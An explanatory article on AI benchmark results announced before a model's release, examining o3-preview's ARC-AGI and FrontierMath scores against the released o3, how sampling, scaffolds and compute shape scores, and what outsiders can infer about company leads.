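# Benchmark results announced before a frontier AI model's public release

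## What is a preview result, and what could it tell an outsider?

A preview result is a test score, or a comparable achievement, that an AI company publishes for a model the public cannot yet use. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all publish such results. OpenAI announced scores for a reasoning model called o3 in December 2024 and released a model of that name in April 2025. Between those dates, o3 was a hidden model, meaning that it existed inside the company but the public could not use it. The released version is the model that a company later offers under the same name or as the stated successor, and it may differ from the system that produced the scores.

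Outsiders study previews because they have little other information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that public knowledge of how companies build and test their most advanced models is limited, especially for systems they use only internally. How much an outsider can conclude from a preview depends on how the company produced the score.

### How a benchmark produces a score

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) in effect defines a benchmark as a set of questions with known correct answers and a scoring rule. For example, GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks in which a model must repair real software.

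Whoever runs a benchmark first chooses which questions to include. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks for o3 and the smaller o4-mini because of infrastructure problems, according to *Why benchmarking is hard*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score between 67% and 71% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23.

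A benchmark result may also depend on the prompt, the text that puts the question to the model, and on settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into an answer. Epoch AI varied both for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and got average scores on GPQA-Diamond between 74% and 80%. The spread may well be due to chance. If we treat the 198 questions as a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/198), or about 3 percentage points at p = 0.77, so a six-point gap between two scores does not establish a difference.

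A sample is one complete attempt by a model at one question. A tester can average the scores of several samples, which steadies the result without raising it. Using extra samples to choose one answer can raise the score. In consensus voting, the tester submits the most common answer among many samples; the label cons@64 means 64 samples. In best-of-n, the tester submits whichever of n samples a judge, often the model itself, rates highest. Both methods use more test-time compute, which is the computation used to answer questions rather than to train the model.

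Most programming tests also need a scaffold, a program that repeatedly prompts the model, gives it tools, and checks or combines its answers. In Epoch AI's comparison, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

A benchmark score also depends on the computing resources available to the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and changed only the limits on computing resources. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Almost 4 of those points came from raising the limits beyond three times the benchmark's specification. Crashes were already rare at that level, but the extra resources let the model try approaches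 that had not been possible before, such as installing large software libraries. On one task, some models begin by installing a standard set of statistics packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution.

The last step is to mark the model's answers. A short program can check multiple-choice answers, and a test suite can check repaired code. Testers often use a second language model to mark free-form answers, and a different marker can produce a noticeably different score.

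A model therefore has many accurate scores on the same benchmark. If it answers a question correctly in 40% of its samples and its mistakes are spread across many wrong answers, it earns 0.4 of a point on average with a single sample. With cons@64, it earns the point almost every time because the right answer wins the vote. If it gives the right answer to another question in 20% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 60%, it almost always loses the point under cons@64. The single-sample score is the better guide for a user who will ask once, and the cons@64 score is better for someone willing to pay for 64 attempts.

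Companies change these settings from one release to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, lists examples. On the mathematics competition AIME, OpenAI scored o1 by a vote over 64 samples and o3 by a vote over 8, then seems to have dropped voting and added tools for GPT-5. Anthropic ran 489 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4. It averaged results over 5 trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. The essay attributes much of this to the rush before a launch.

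It also matters who ran the test. A score is self-reported if the developer, or people it chose, ran and marked the test. Self-reported scores are not necessarily inflated. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for a selection of top models with its own runs and found no statistically significant differences, though with so few questions the comparison could easily miss an inflation of two or three points. Outsiders have sometimes measured lower scores than developers reported. For example, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which outsiders measured 65.2% for Google's Gemini on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where Google's own paper had reported 71.8%. Both checks required access to the models, and outsiders can't access a model that isn't public unless the company lets them.

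### From a score to a company's position

An outsider who wants to know how far ahead a company is must start with the published score, work out the conditions of the test, use them to judge the model's ability, and then use that ability to judge the company's position against its rivals.

Benchmark results are often published without the test conditions. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that OpenAI publishes many results without giving the number of trials or explaining how it ran the test. Once a model is released, an outsider can rerun the benchmark under known conditions, but before then there is usually only the company's account. If that account omits the number of samples, a reader cannot tell a strong model from a weaker one that was sampled many times.

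Even if the company discloses everything, a high score may not show ability, because test questions may have leaked into the training data and the model may be recalling answers it could not have worked out. A held-out set, meaning test questions whose answers the developer has not seen, reduces that risk. A model may also succeed once but not reliably. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on eight runs in a row. They also object that developers choose which results to publish and can leave out the failures, so a reader may see only the areas where the model does best.

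Another reason a score close to 100% is a poor measure is that once a model can do nearly everything on a test, further ability barely raises its score. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model that converts scores on a hard mathematics benchmark into ECI, Epoch AI's index of general capability. In its hypothetical examples, a score of 50% gives an estimate of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% gives 176, give or take 4. The higher score indicates a stronger model, but the estimate is about five times less precise.

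The step from ability to competitive position is probably the weakest. An outsider wants to compare one company's hidden model with its rivals' hidden models, but a preview covers only one side. If company A previews a model in January, and company B has an equally good one running internally in February but says nothing about it until its release in June, anyone who compares A's preview with B's products will see a lead of five months when the real gap was one. Even public access does not settle the order of the very top models. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran their own benchmark every day in the second half of August 2026 and found that the three best public models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, frequently swapped places.

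Doubt accumulates across the steps. An outsider who is 80% sure of each of the three steps, given the ones before it, should be only about 51% sure that all three are right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

More disclosure would help with some of this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies publish a few benchmark scores for the models they use internally, explain how those models relate to the public ones, and state what share of the computation for running models internally goes to those models. That share matters because a company can get much better results from the same model by using more test-time compute.

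### Four kinds of preview

What an outsider can eventually check depends on what becomes of the model. Previews fall into four kinds:

- A model soon released: OpenAI announced o3-mini on 20 December 2024 and released it on 31 January 2025.
- A model released in altered form: ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, uses the name o3-preview for the o3 system it tested in December 2024, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different.
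- A research system not meant for release: in July 2025 OpenAI reported a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad from an experimental model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a statement reproduced on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ruled out releasing anything that capable "for many months".
- A model withheld or given to selected partners: on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access while helping defenders to patch them, as Ding (2026) recounts in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

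When the company releases the model within weeks of the preview, outsiders mainly get the news earlier and can soon test the claim. If the company changes the model before release, those tests can mislead, since a disappointing score from the released version does not show that the earlier score was wrong. Outsiders may never get to test a research system, and its result is best read as evidence of what the company's methods can do at some unknown cost. If a company withholds a model, that does not mean the model is unfinished. On the day of the announcement, outsiders often cannot tell which kind of preview it is, and the company may not know either, because plans change.

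### Who acts on these signals

Rival companies react fastest. According to Ding, OpenAI says it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Governments need advance knowledge of AI capabilities to plan regulation, purchasing and defence. California's law SB 53 already requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what they must disclose about the internal models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, advises officials to tie their plans to observable triggers, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their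 own. It also warns that outsiders who use indirect signals to estimate how far AI has automated AI research will do far worse than the laboratories could by tracking it themselves.

Forecasters revise their estimates as models appear. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes one such revision. At the start of 2025, just after the o3 preview, its author saw about a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. The author lowered that to about 15% after the year's releases, including GPT-5, brought no very large jump. Investors are also an audience for previews, and their spending can inform forecasts. Sarma and colleagues count capital spending among the inputs with real predictive value. A forecaster who counts both a striking preview and the investment it attracted may be counting the same evidence twice.

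The highest-stakes question is whether a leading company will slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The usual obstacle, experts told Fortune (2026), is that a company slowing down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. A leader that would slow down if it were sure of its lead has to consider that a competitor may have an equally good model it hasn't announced.

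Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model how hidden progress affects a mutual slowdown between two firms. Each firm chooses a development speed between zero and one, while safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is below one. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In a slowdown, both firms develop at speed g. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag L, when the other deploys its model, so a firm that secretly develops at full speed gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can notice. If g is one half and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival can then switch to full speed too, but it cannot catch up because both firms are now moving equally fast.

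How much the lag matters depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low enough, the firms cannot sustain a slowdown however short the lag, and if it is high enough, they can sustain one however long the lag. In between, a slowdown survives only while the lag stays below a cutoff. In this range, the firms can gain by committing to reveal their progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company. A preview result also shortens the lag if the rival believes it, but the company chooses the date, the test and the conditions.

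The lag before public release may well grow. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers discussed what companies would do with models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected public deployment. But participants said that commercial pressure, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about capabilities push the other way.

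## What did o3's ARC-AGI scores measure, and how did the released model do?

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize presented o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles on which language models had done badly for years. Outsiders know more about this preview than about most because ARC Prize ran the test on unpublished puzzles and reported how many samples o3-preview took and how much text it wrote. Four months later, ARC Prize tested the released version on the same puzzles.

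### The puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new from a few examples. A puzzle typically shows three pairs of grids, each with an input and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In a simple puzzle, the input contains several coloured shapes and the rule removes the top and bottom ones.

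Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours, and the test-taker gets two attempts at each test input (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). An attempt is correct only if every cell is right. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it requires no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children pick up by about age four, such as objects and counting. Testers normally give a language model the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

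Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The average person does worse. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists four sets of puzzles: an easy public training set, a hard public evaluation set, a private set and a semi-private set. The semi-private set exists because testing a commercial model requires sending the puzzles to the company's servers. According to *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*, ARC Prize tests such models on 100 semi-private puzzles to prevent leaks from the private set, which it saves for its own competition. A company could in principle keep the semi-private questions, but it doesn't receive the answers.

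### Who controlled the test

ARC Prize supplied the puzzles for o3-preview and marked the answers, so the scores were not self-reported, unlike the score OpenAI announced for o3 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. ARC Prize takes donations from individuals, foundations and AI companies, and says sponsors get no privileged access to the hidden puzzles.

OpenAI still controlled much of the process. It invited ARC Prize to take part in its launch event and chose the two levels of compute for the test. According to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, OpenAI also told the testers to set a "sample" parameter as well as the usual reasoning-effort setting. ARC Prize could count the samples and tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) but could not see how the system turned many samples into an answer.

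### Six samples and 1,024 samples

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two sets of puzzles at both levels of compute. The last column here shows the total tokens divided by the number of puzzles and samples.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | about 56,000 |
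| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | about 56,000 |
| Public evaluation (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | about 46,000 |
| Public evaluation (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | about 23,000 |

On the semi-private set, the average sample was about the same length in both settings. It was about 55,800 tokens with 6 samples per puzzle (33.5 million ÷ (100 × 6)) and about 55,700 with 1,024 (5.7 billion ÷ (100 × 1,024)). The higher score therefore came from taking more samples, not from longer reasoning within each one. The samples must also have run largely in parallel, because 170 times as many tokens took only about 11 times as long (13.8 minutes per puzzle, compared with 1.3).

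The rules allow two attempts per test input, so the system had to choose among the 1,024 answers. OpenAI didn't publish how it did this. ARC Prize's later post describes a vote among samples as the usual technique. In the December report, Chollet speculated that o3 also searched through possible chains of reasoning, using a second model to identify the promising ones.

The public set doesn't fit the pattern, because its samples appear to be half as long in the 1,024-sample run as in the six-sample run. The larger run's token total would make sense if the system had taken about 512 samples of the usual length, but ARC Prize doesn't explain the discrepancy.

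According to ARC Prize, one setting used 172 times as much compute as the other, or about 7.4 doublings. The semi-private score rose by 11.8 points, an average of 1.6 points per doubling. Because there are only two measurements, the score might have risen quickly over the first few doublings and then hardly at all.

With only 100 puzzles, luck can also affect the scores considerably. The standard error is 4.3 points for the 75.7% score and 3.3 points for the 87.5% score. If the puzzles were drawn at random from a larger pool, o3-preview's true score with six samples could easily be anywhere from 67% to 84%. The gain from extra samples is probably real, because both settings were tested on the same puzzles and much of the luck cancels out. But the data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 points per doubling of the number of samples.

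Chollet called the result a breakthrough at the time. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%, and the best verified score on the public leaderboard just before o3 was 53.6%, from a scaffold that the developer Jeremy Berman had built around a language model. Chollet argued that nobody could have reached o3's scores by giving GPT-4 more compute. That fits the six-sample result, which was already most of the final score. But he also noted in the same report that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the private set. o3 was new because it did so well as a single system that OpenAI intended as a general model.

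### What did it cost?

ARC Prize had a $10,000 cost limit for its public leaderboard, so it needed a price for a model that OpenAI wasn't selling. It multiplied the number of tokens by the token price of another OpenAI model, and it twice changed which model's price it used.

The original estimate for the 1,024-sample setting was around $3,000 per puzzle, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. Each puzzle took 57 million tokens, which implies a price of just over $50 per million. In March 2025, ARC Prize instead based its estimate on the price of o1-pro, the most expensive model OpenAI then offered, and the estimate rose to about $30,000. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, and the estimate fell to $4,560. For the six-sample setting, the estimated cost per puzzle rose from roughly $20 to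 $200, then fell to $27.

None of these figures is what OpenAI spent. The token counts stayed the same, so the later fall in the estimate doesn't mean that the December 2024 run used less computation than people had thought.

One row of ARC Prize's published table seems not to have been updated in the last revision. It lists the six-sample run on the public set at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle. The run used 111 million tokens, which works out to about $600 per million, compared with $80 per million in each of the other three rows. At $80, the run would have cost about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle. The listed figure is also odd because it makes a public puzzle six times as expensive as a semi-private one, although o3-preview wrote less text for it.

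The semi-private run that scored 75.7% cost $2,680 at o3-pro's price but about $20,000 at o1-pro's, so whether it met the leaderboard's cost limit depends on which price is used.

### The released model

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set that ARC Prize had launched in March, it scored 1.9% with low effort and 2.9% with medium.

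The medium score is a slightly conservative estimate because the model returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%.

With high reasoning effort, most requests timed out or failed. The model returned answers to only 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right. This is similar to o3-preview's score, but the two aren't comparable because the 37 puzzles tended to be easier ones. ARC Prize found that answers that came back sooner were more often correct, and that the puzzles with no answer tended to be ones that models with less compute also failed. The roughly 30 correct answers alone show only that the score on all 100 puzzles could be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

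ARC Prize later obtained a full result of 60.8%, at $0.50 per puzzle, which appears in its June 2025 comparison of reasoning systems. The partial score was therefore about 21 points too high. If the model again solved about 30 of the original 37 puzzles, it solved only about 48% of the other 63.

This full result is also the fairest one to compare with the preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* compared the preview's 76% and 88% at low and high compute with the released model's 41% and 53% at low and medium. However, the preview's labels referred to the number of samples, while the released model's refer to how much it reasons before it answers. The released model's best full score is 14.9 points below the preview's low-compute score. If the two runs had used separate sets of puzzles, the standard error of that difference would be about 6.5 points, and it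 is probably smaller because they used the same ones. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but it could account for several points.

### Why did the score fall?

ARC Prize listed five differences between o3-preview and the released o3, largely from what OpenAI had told it.

- OpenAI released a different model. The Decoder reported that it was also smaller. A smaller model will often do worse on hard puzzles, so this could explain much of the drop, though "a different model" covers almost any change OpenAI might have made.
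- The released o3 accepts images, and o3-preview handled only text. This is unlikely to matter much by itself, since ARC Prize presents the puzzles as text. It is possible that training on images cost the model some ability with text, but there is no direct evidence of that.
- OpenAI said that the product does not offer the level of test-time compute it had made available for o3-preview. This is a strong candidate, because extra samples raised the preview's score.
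- OpenAI had trained o3-preview on part of ARC-AGI-1, and said it had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles. Practice with the format and with typical rules could plausibly be worth many points.
- OpenAI tuned the released model for chat and other product uses. That may have weakened it on puzzles that few customers need to solve.

Going from six samples to one halves the compute about 2.6 times. At 1.6 points per halving, that would lower the score by only about 4 points, well short of the 14.9-point gap. But that rate was measured between 6 and 1,024 samples. Nobody published a measurement below six, and the first few samples may well add more than later ones.

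OpenAI also sells o3-pro, a more expensive version of the released model. In ARC Prize's June comparison, o3-pro with high reasoning effort scored 59.3% at $4.16 per puzzle. It cost eight times as much as o3 and did no better. At $80 per million tokens, $4.16 buys about 52,000 tokens, whereas o3-preview's six samples used about 335,000. The result suggests that moderate extra spending doesn't close the gap, but it doesn't rule out that a budget as large as o3-preview's would.

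The effect of the training data is even harder to judge. The December report says OpenAI trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of its 400 puzzles. The April report says 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could include public evaluation puzzles too. If it did, the public scores of 82.8% and 91.5% would be suspect, but the semi-private scores would still come from puzzles outside the training data. The more specific December wording is probably right. Training on the public training set broke no rule, because Chollet designed it to teach the format and the basic concepts. But it gave o3-preview preparation that the released o3 apparently lacked.

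Because OpenAI changed all five things at once, the two sets of scores can't show how much each one contributed. Isolating the effect of the training data would require testing two versions of o3-preview that differed only in whether they had trained on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize noted in December that it had not tested a version that hadn't trained on them. Isolating the effect of sampling would require running o3-preview with a single sample, or the released o3 with six or 1,024 samples and o3-preview's method of choosing an answer. Only OpenAI could run most of these tests.

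### Does a correct grid show abstract reasoning?

Training on similar puzzles can help a model even if it has never seen the hidden ones. Chollet and colleagues now believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, because their public and hidden puzzles closely resemble each other. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those digits. Its training evidently included a lot of ARC data. Chollet and colleagues could not say how much this helped its score, or whether Google had intended it.

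In another case, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the model had trained only on the public training set. Anthropic then corrected this to say that the model had trained on a reshuffled mixture of both public sets, but not on the semi-private puzzles used for its reported score.

Beger and colleagues tested whether models find the rules the puzzles' designers intended. They gave the released o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, a simpler ARC-style benchmark built around 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside". Each model had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. With medium reasoning effort and no tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right in a single attempt, against 73% for human participants.

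The models' rules relied on unintended patterns considerably more often than people's rules did. In the puzzle about removing the top and bottom shapes, Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and delete the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the digits are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. On another puzzle, Claude and Gemini reached the right grid through rules that also relied on unintended patterns.

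A model's stated rule might not be the one it used, so Beger and colleagues compared the models' rules with the grids they produced. The two matched in over 90% of the cases examined. When the researchers gave the models the same puzzles as pictures, o3's score without tools fell to 5.6%. Many of the rules the models gave for the pictures captured the intended idea, but the models failed to apply them. Accuracy can therefore make a model look better or worse at abstraction than it is.

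All of this concerns the released o3 and an easier test, but it is a reason not to treat 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 as 87.5% of some general reasoning ability. Chollet warned against a similar reading in December 2024. He pointed out that o3-preview still failed some very easy puzzles, and predicted that it might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with high compute.

### When did released models reach the preview's scores?

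It took about nine months for a system built on a released model to pass 75.7%. In August 2025, xAI's Grok 4 led with about 68% at roughly $1 per puzzle, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 65.7% at $0.51, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*.

Two scaffolds reached that level in September. One, called Efficient Evolutionary Program Synthesis, scored 77.1%, according to Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*. Berman reports in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that the other scored 79.6% at $8.42 per puzzle. Berman's program prompts Grok 4 to write 30 sets of plain-English instructions for solving a puzzle and tests each on the example pairs, where the right output is known. If none works perfectly, Grok 4 revises the best five one at a time, then writes five more that combine ideas from the best ones. Like o3-preview, the program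 gets its score from many attempts, but outsiders can read its code.

Among single models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% in November at $0.49 per puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). With 100 puzzles, that is effectively a tie with the 75.7% the preview scored at its cheaper setting. Claude Opus 4.5 probably passed 75.7% later that month, since it led Gemini 3 Pro by 37.6% to 31% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where ARC Prize (2025) ranked it the best commercial model.

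On 11 December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro became the first released model to beat the o3 preview's 87.5%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports 90.5% for the Pro version and 86.2% for the standard reasoning version. Gemini 3 Deep Think had equalled 87.5% in November, but it was also a preview and cost an estimated $44 per puzzle.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
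| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| June 2025 | o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| September 2025 | Berman's scaffold with Grok 4 | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |

The three-point margin between GPT-5.2 Pro and o3-preview is smaller than the sampling error, so "late 2025" is a better answer than an exact date. The fall in cost is much larger than any such error, but its size depends on the price that ARC Prize assigned to the preview. In a post quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, ARC Prize calculated a 390-fold improvement in efficiency by comparing GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 with about $4,500. It had revised the preview's price the day before GPT-5.2 came out. The improvement would have been about 2,900-fold at the March 2025 price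 and about 260-fold at the original price. Berman's claim to be 25 times as efficient as o3 also depends on the price used. It relied on the $200 estimate, and at $27 the factor is about three.

ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish between the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between June and November 2026 that all scored exactly 98.5%. Different models are unlikely to get the same score by chance, so the remaining 1.5% may come from one or two puzzles with ambiguous or faulty answers. On ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 scored 6.5% at its best setting, while GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026.

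## Why did OpenAI report 25% on FrontierMath when outsiders measured about 10%?

On the day that OpenAI and ARC Prize presented o3's puzzle scores, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. OpenAI ran this test itself. It had paid for the benchmark and had most of the answers. When Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%.

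### The benchmark and the December claim

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, when older mathematics tests had become too easy to show differences between the best models. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new problems for it, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them secret. The original 300 problems fall into three tiers. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate or olympiad problems, Tier 2 to advanced graduate work and Tier 3 to exploratory research early in a doctorate. The mathematician Terence Tao saw some of the research-level problems before the launch and thought AI might be unable to solve the hardest ones for several years.

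A program marks the answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct answer gets the point regardless of the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI's chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, shows 25.2% for o3 and 2.0% for the best earlier model. OpenAI's Mark Chen said that o3 had passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI didn't explain what those settings were. The number of problems is also uncertain. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used an early version with 180 problems, but a single run on 180 problems can't score 25.2% if each answer is either right or wrong (45 correct would be 25.0% and 46 would be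 25.6%). The figure could be an average over several runs.

OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3, which matched what Epoch AI later measured. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote in March 2025 that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each included two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Glazer did not know what produced the higher scores and suggested "some combination of extreme compute, tool use, scaffolding, majority vote, etc."

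### The retests

Epoch AI published its result for the released o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after the release. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that o3 scored about 10%, while o4-mini, a smaller model released the same day, scored between 15% and 19%. On Epoch AI's 290 problems, the standard error of o3's score is about 1.8 percentage points. The standard error of OpenAI's figure is about 3.2 points if it came from one run on 180 problems. These errors are too small for chance to plausibly explain the 15-point gap between the two o3 scores.

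A similar gap had already appeared with o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model, with high reasoning effort and a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, while Epoch AI measured 11%.

| Model | Tester | Score | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | OpenAI | 25.2% | "aggressive" test-time compute |
| o3-preview | OpenAI | 10% or less | none |
| o3-mini, high effort | OpenAI | over 32% | Python tool, first attempt |
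| o3-mini, high effort | Epoch AI | 11% | Epoch AI's scaffold |
| Released o3 | Epoch AI | about 10% | Epoch AI's scaffold, 290 problems |

OpenAI's figures show o3-mini doing better than the larger o3 had a month earlier, which suggests that the set-up mattered a lot. OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results also differed on which problems were hard. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of Tier 3, barely below its overall score. Epoch AI tested o3-mini at medium effort and found it did much better on Tier 1 than on the other two tiers.

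### Weighing the explanations

Epoch AI suggests the gap may exist because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, more test-time compute, or a different set of problems. Another possible reason is that OpenAI changed the model before releasing it.

The change of problems can't explain all of the gap for either o3-preview or o3-mini. If all 180 of the early problems were still among Epoch AI's 290, and o3-preview would have failed all of the other 110, its 45 or so correct answers would still have given it a score of 15.5% (45 ÷ 290). The same calculation gives 20% for o3-mini, compared with the 11% that Epoch AI measured. The change probably explains much less than these extreme cases allow, because the models are unlikely to have failed every added problem.

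The change of model is harder to rule out, since the released o3 was smaller than o3-preview and differed from it in other ways. But the lower December figure suggests that the change isn't needed to explain the gap. If both December scores came from the same system on the same problems, the test conditions alone raised o3-preview's score from 10% or less to 25%, and the released model matched the lower score. The released o3 might still have fallen short of 25% under the aggressive settings, which only OpenAI could have tested.

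The remaining possible explanations are compute and the scaffold. Glazer had read the reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run and described it as extremely long. The model repeatedly checked its work, caught many of its errors, and backtracked until it reached a high-confidence answer. Glazer was "pretty sure" that no member of the public could get that level of performance from the model.

Epoch AI's test had a much tighter token limit. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold, to 1,000,000 tokens per problem, because models were increasingly exceeding the old one, so the earlier limit must have been about 100,000, including everything the model read. For comparison, o3-preview wrote about 56,000 tokens per sample on ARC's coloured grids, which most people find far easier than research mathematics. Some failures in Epoch AI's April test may have been attempts that ran out of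 tokens.

Extra attempts also help on these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the benchmark's hardest problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 20% without tools when it had eight tries at each problem. If o3's 25.2% also relied on several tries, the score depends heavily on whether the system had to pick one answer or got the point if any of them was right, and OpenAI didn't say which.

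Compute and scaffolding together probably account for most of the gap. It may not be possible to separate their effects, since a scaffold often lets a model use more compute.

### Who owned the problems?

On the day OpenAI announced o3, the public learned from a footnote in the fifth version of Epoch AI's paper that OpenAI had supported FrontierMath. Epoch AI gave a fuller account in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

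Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open.

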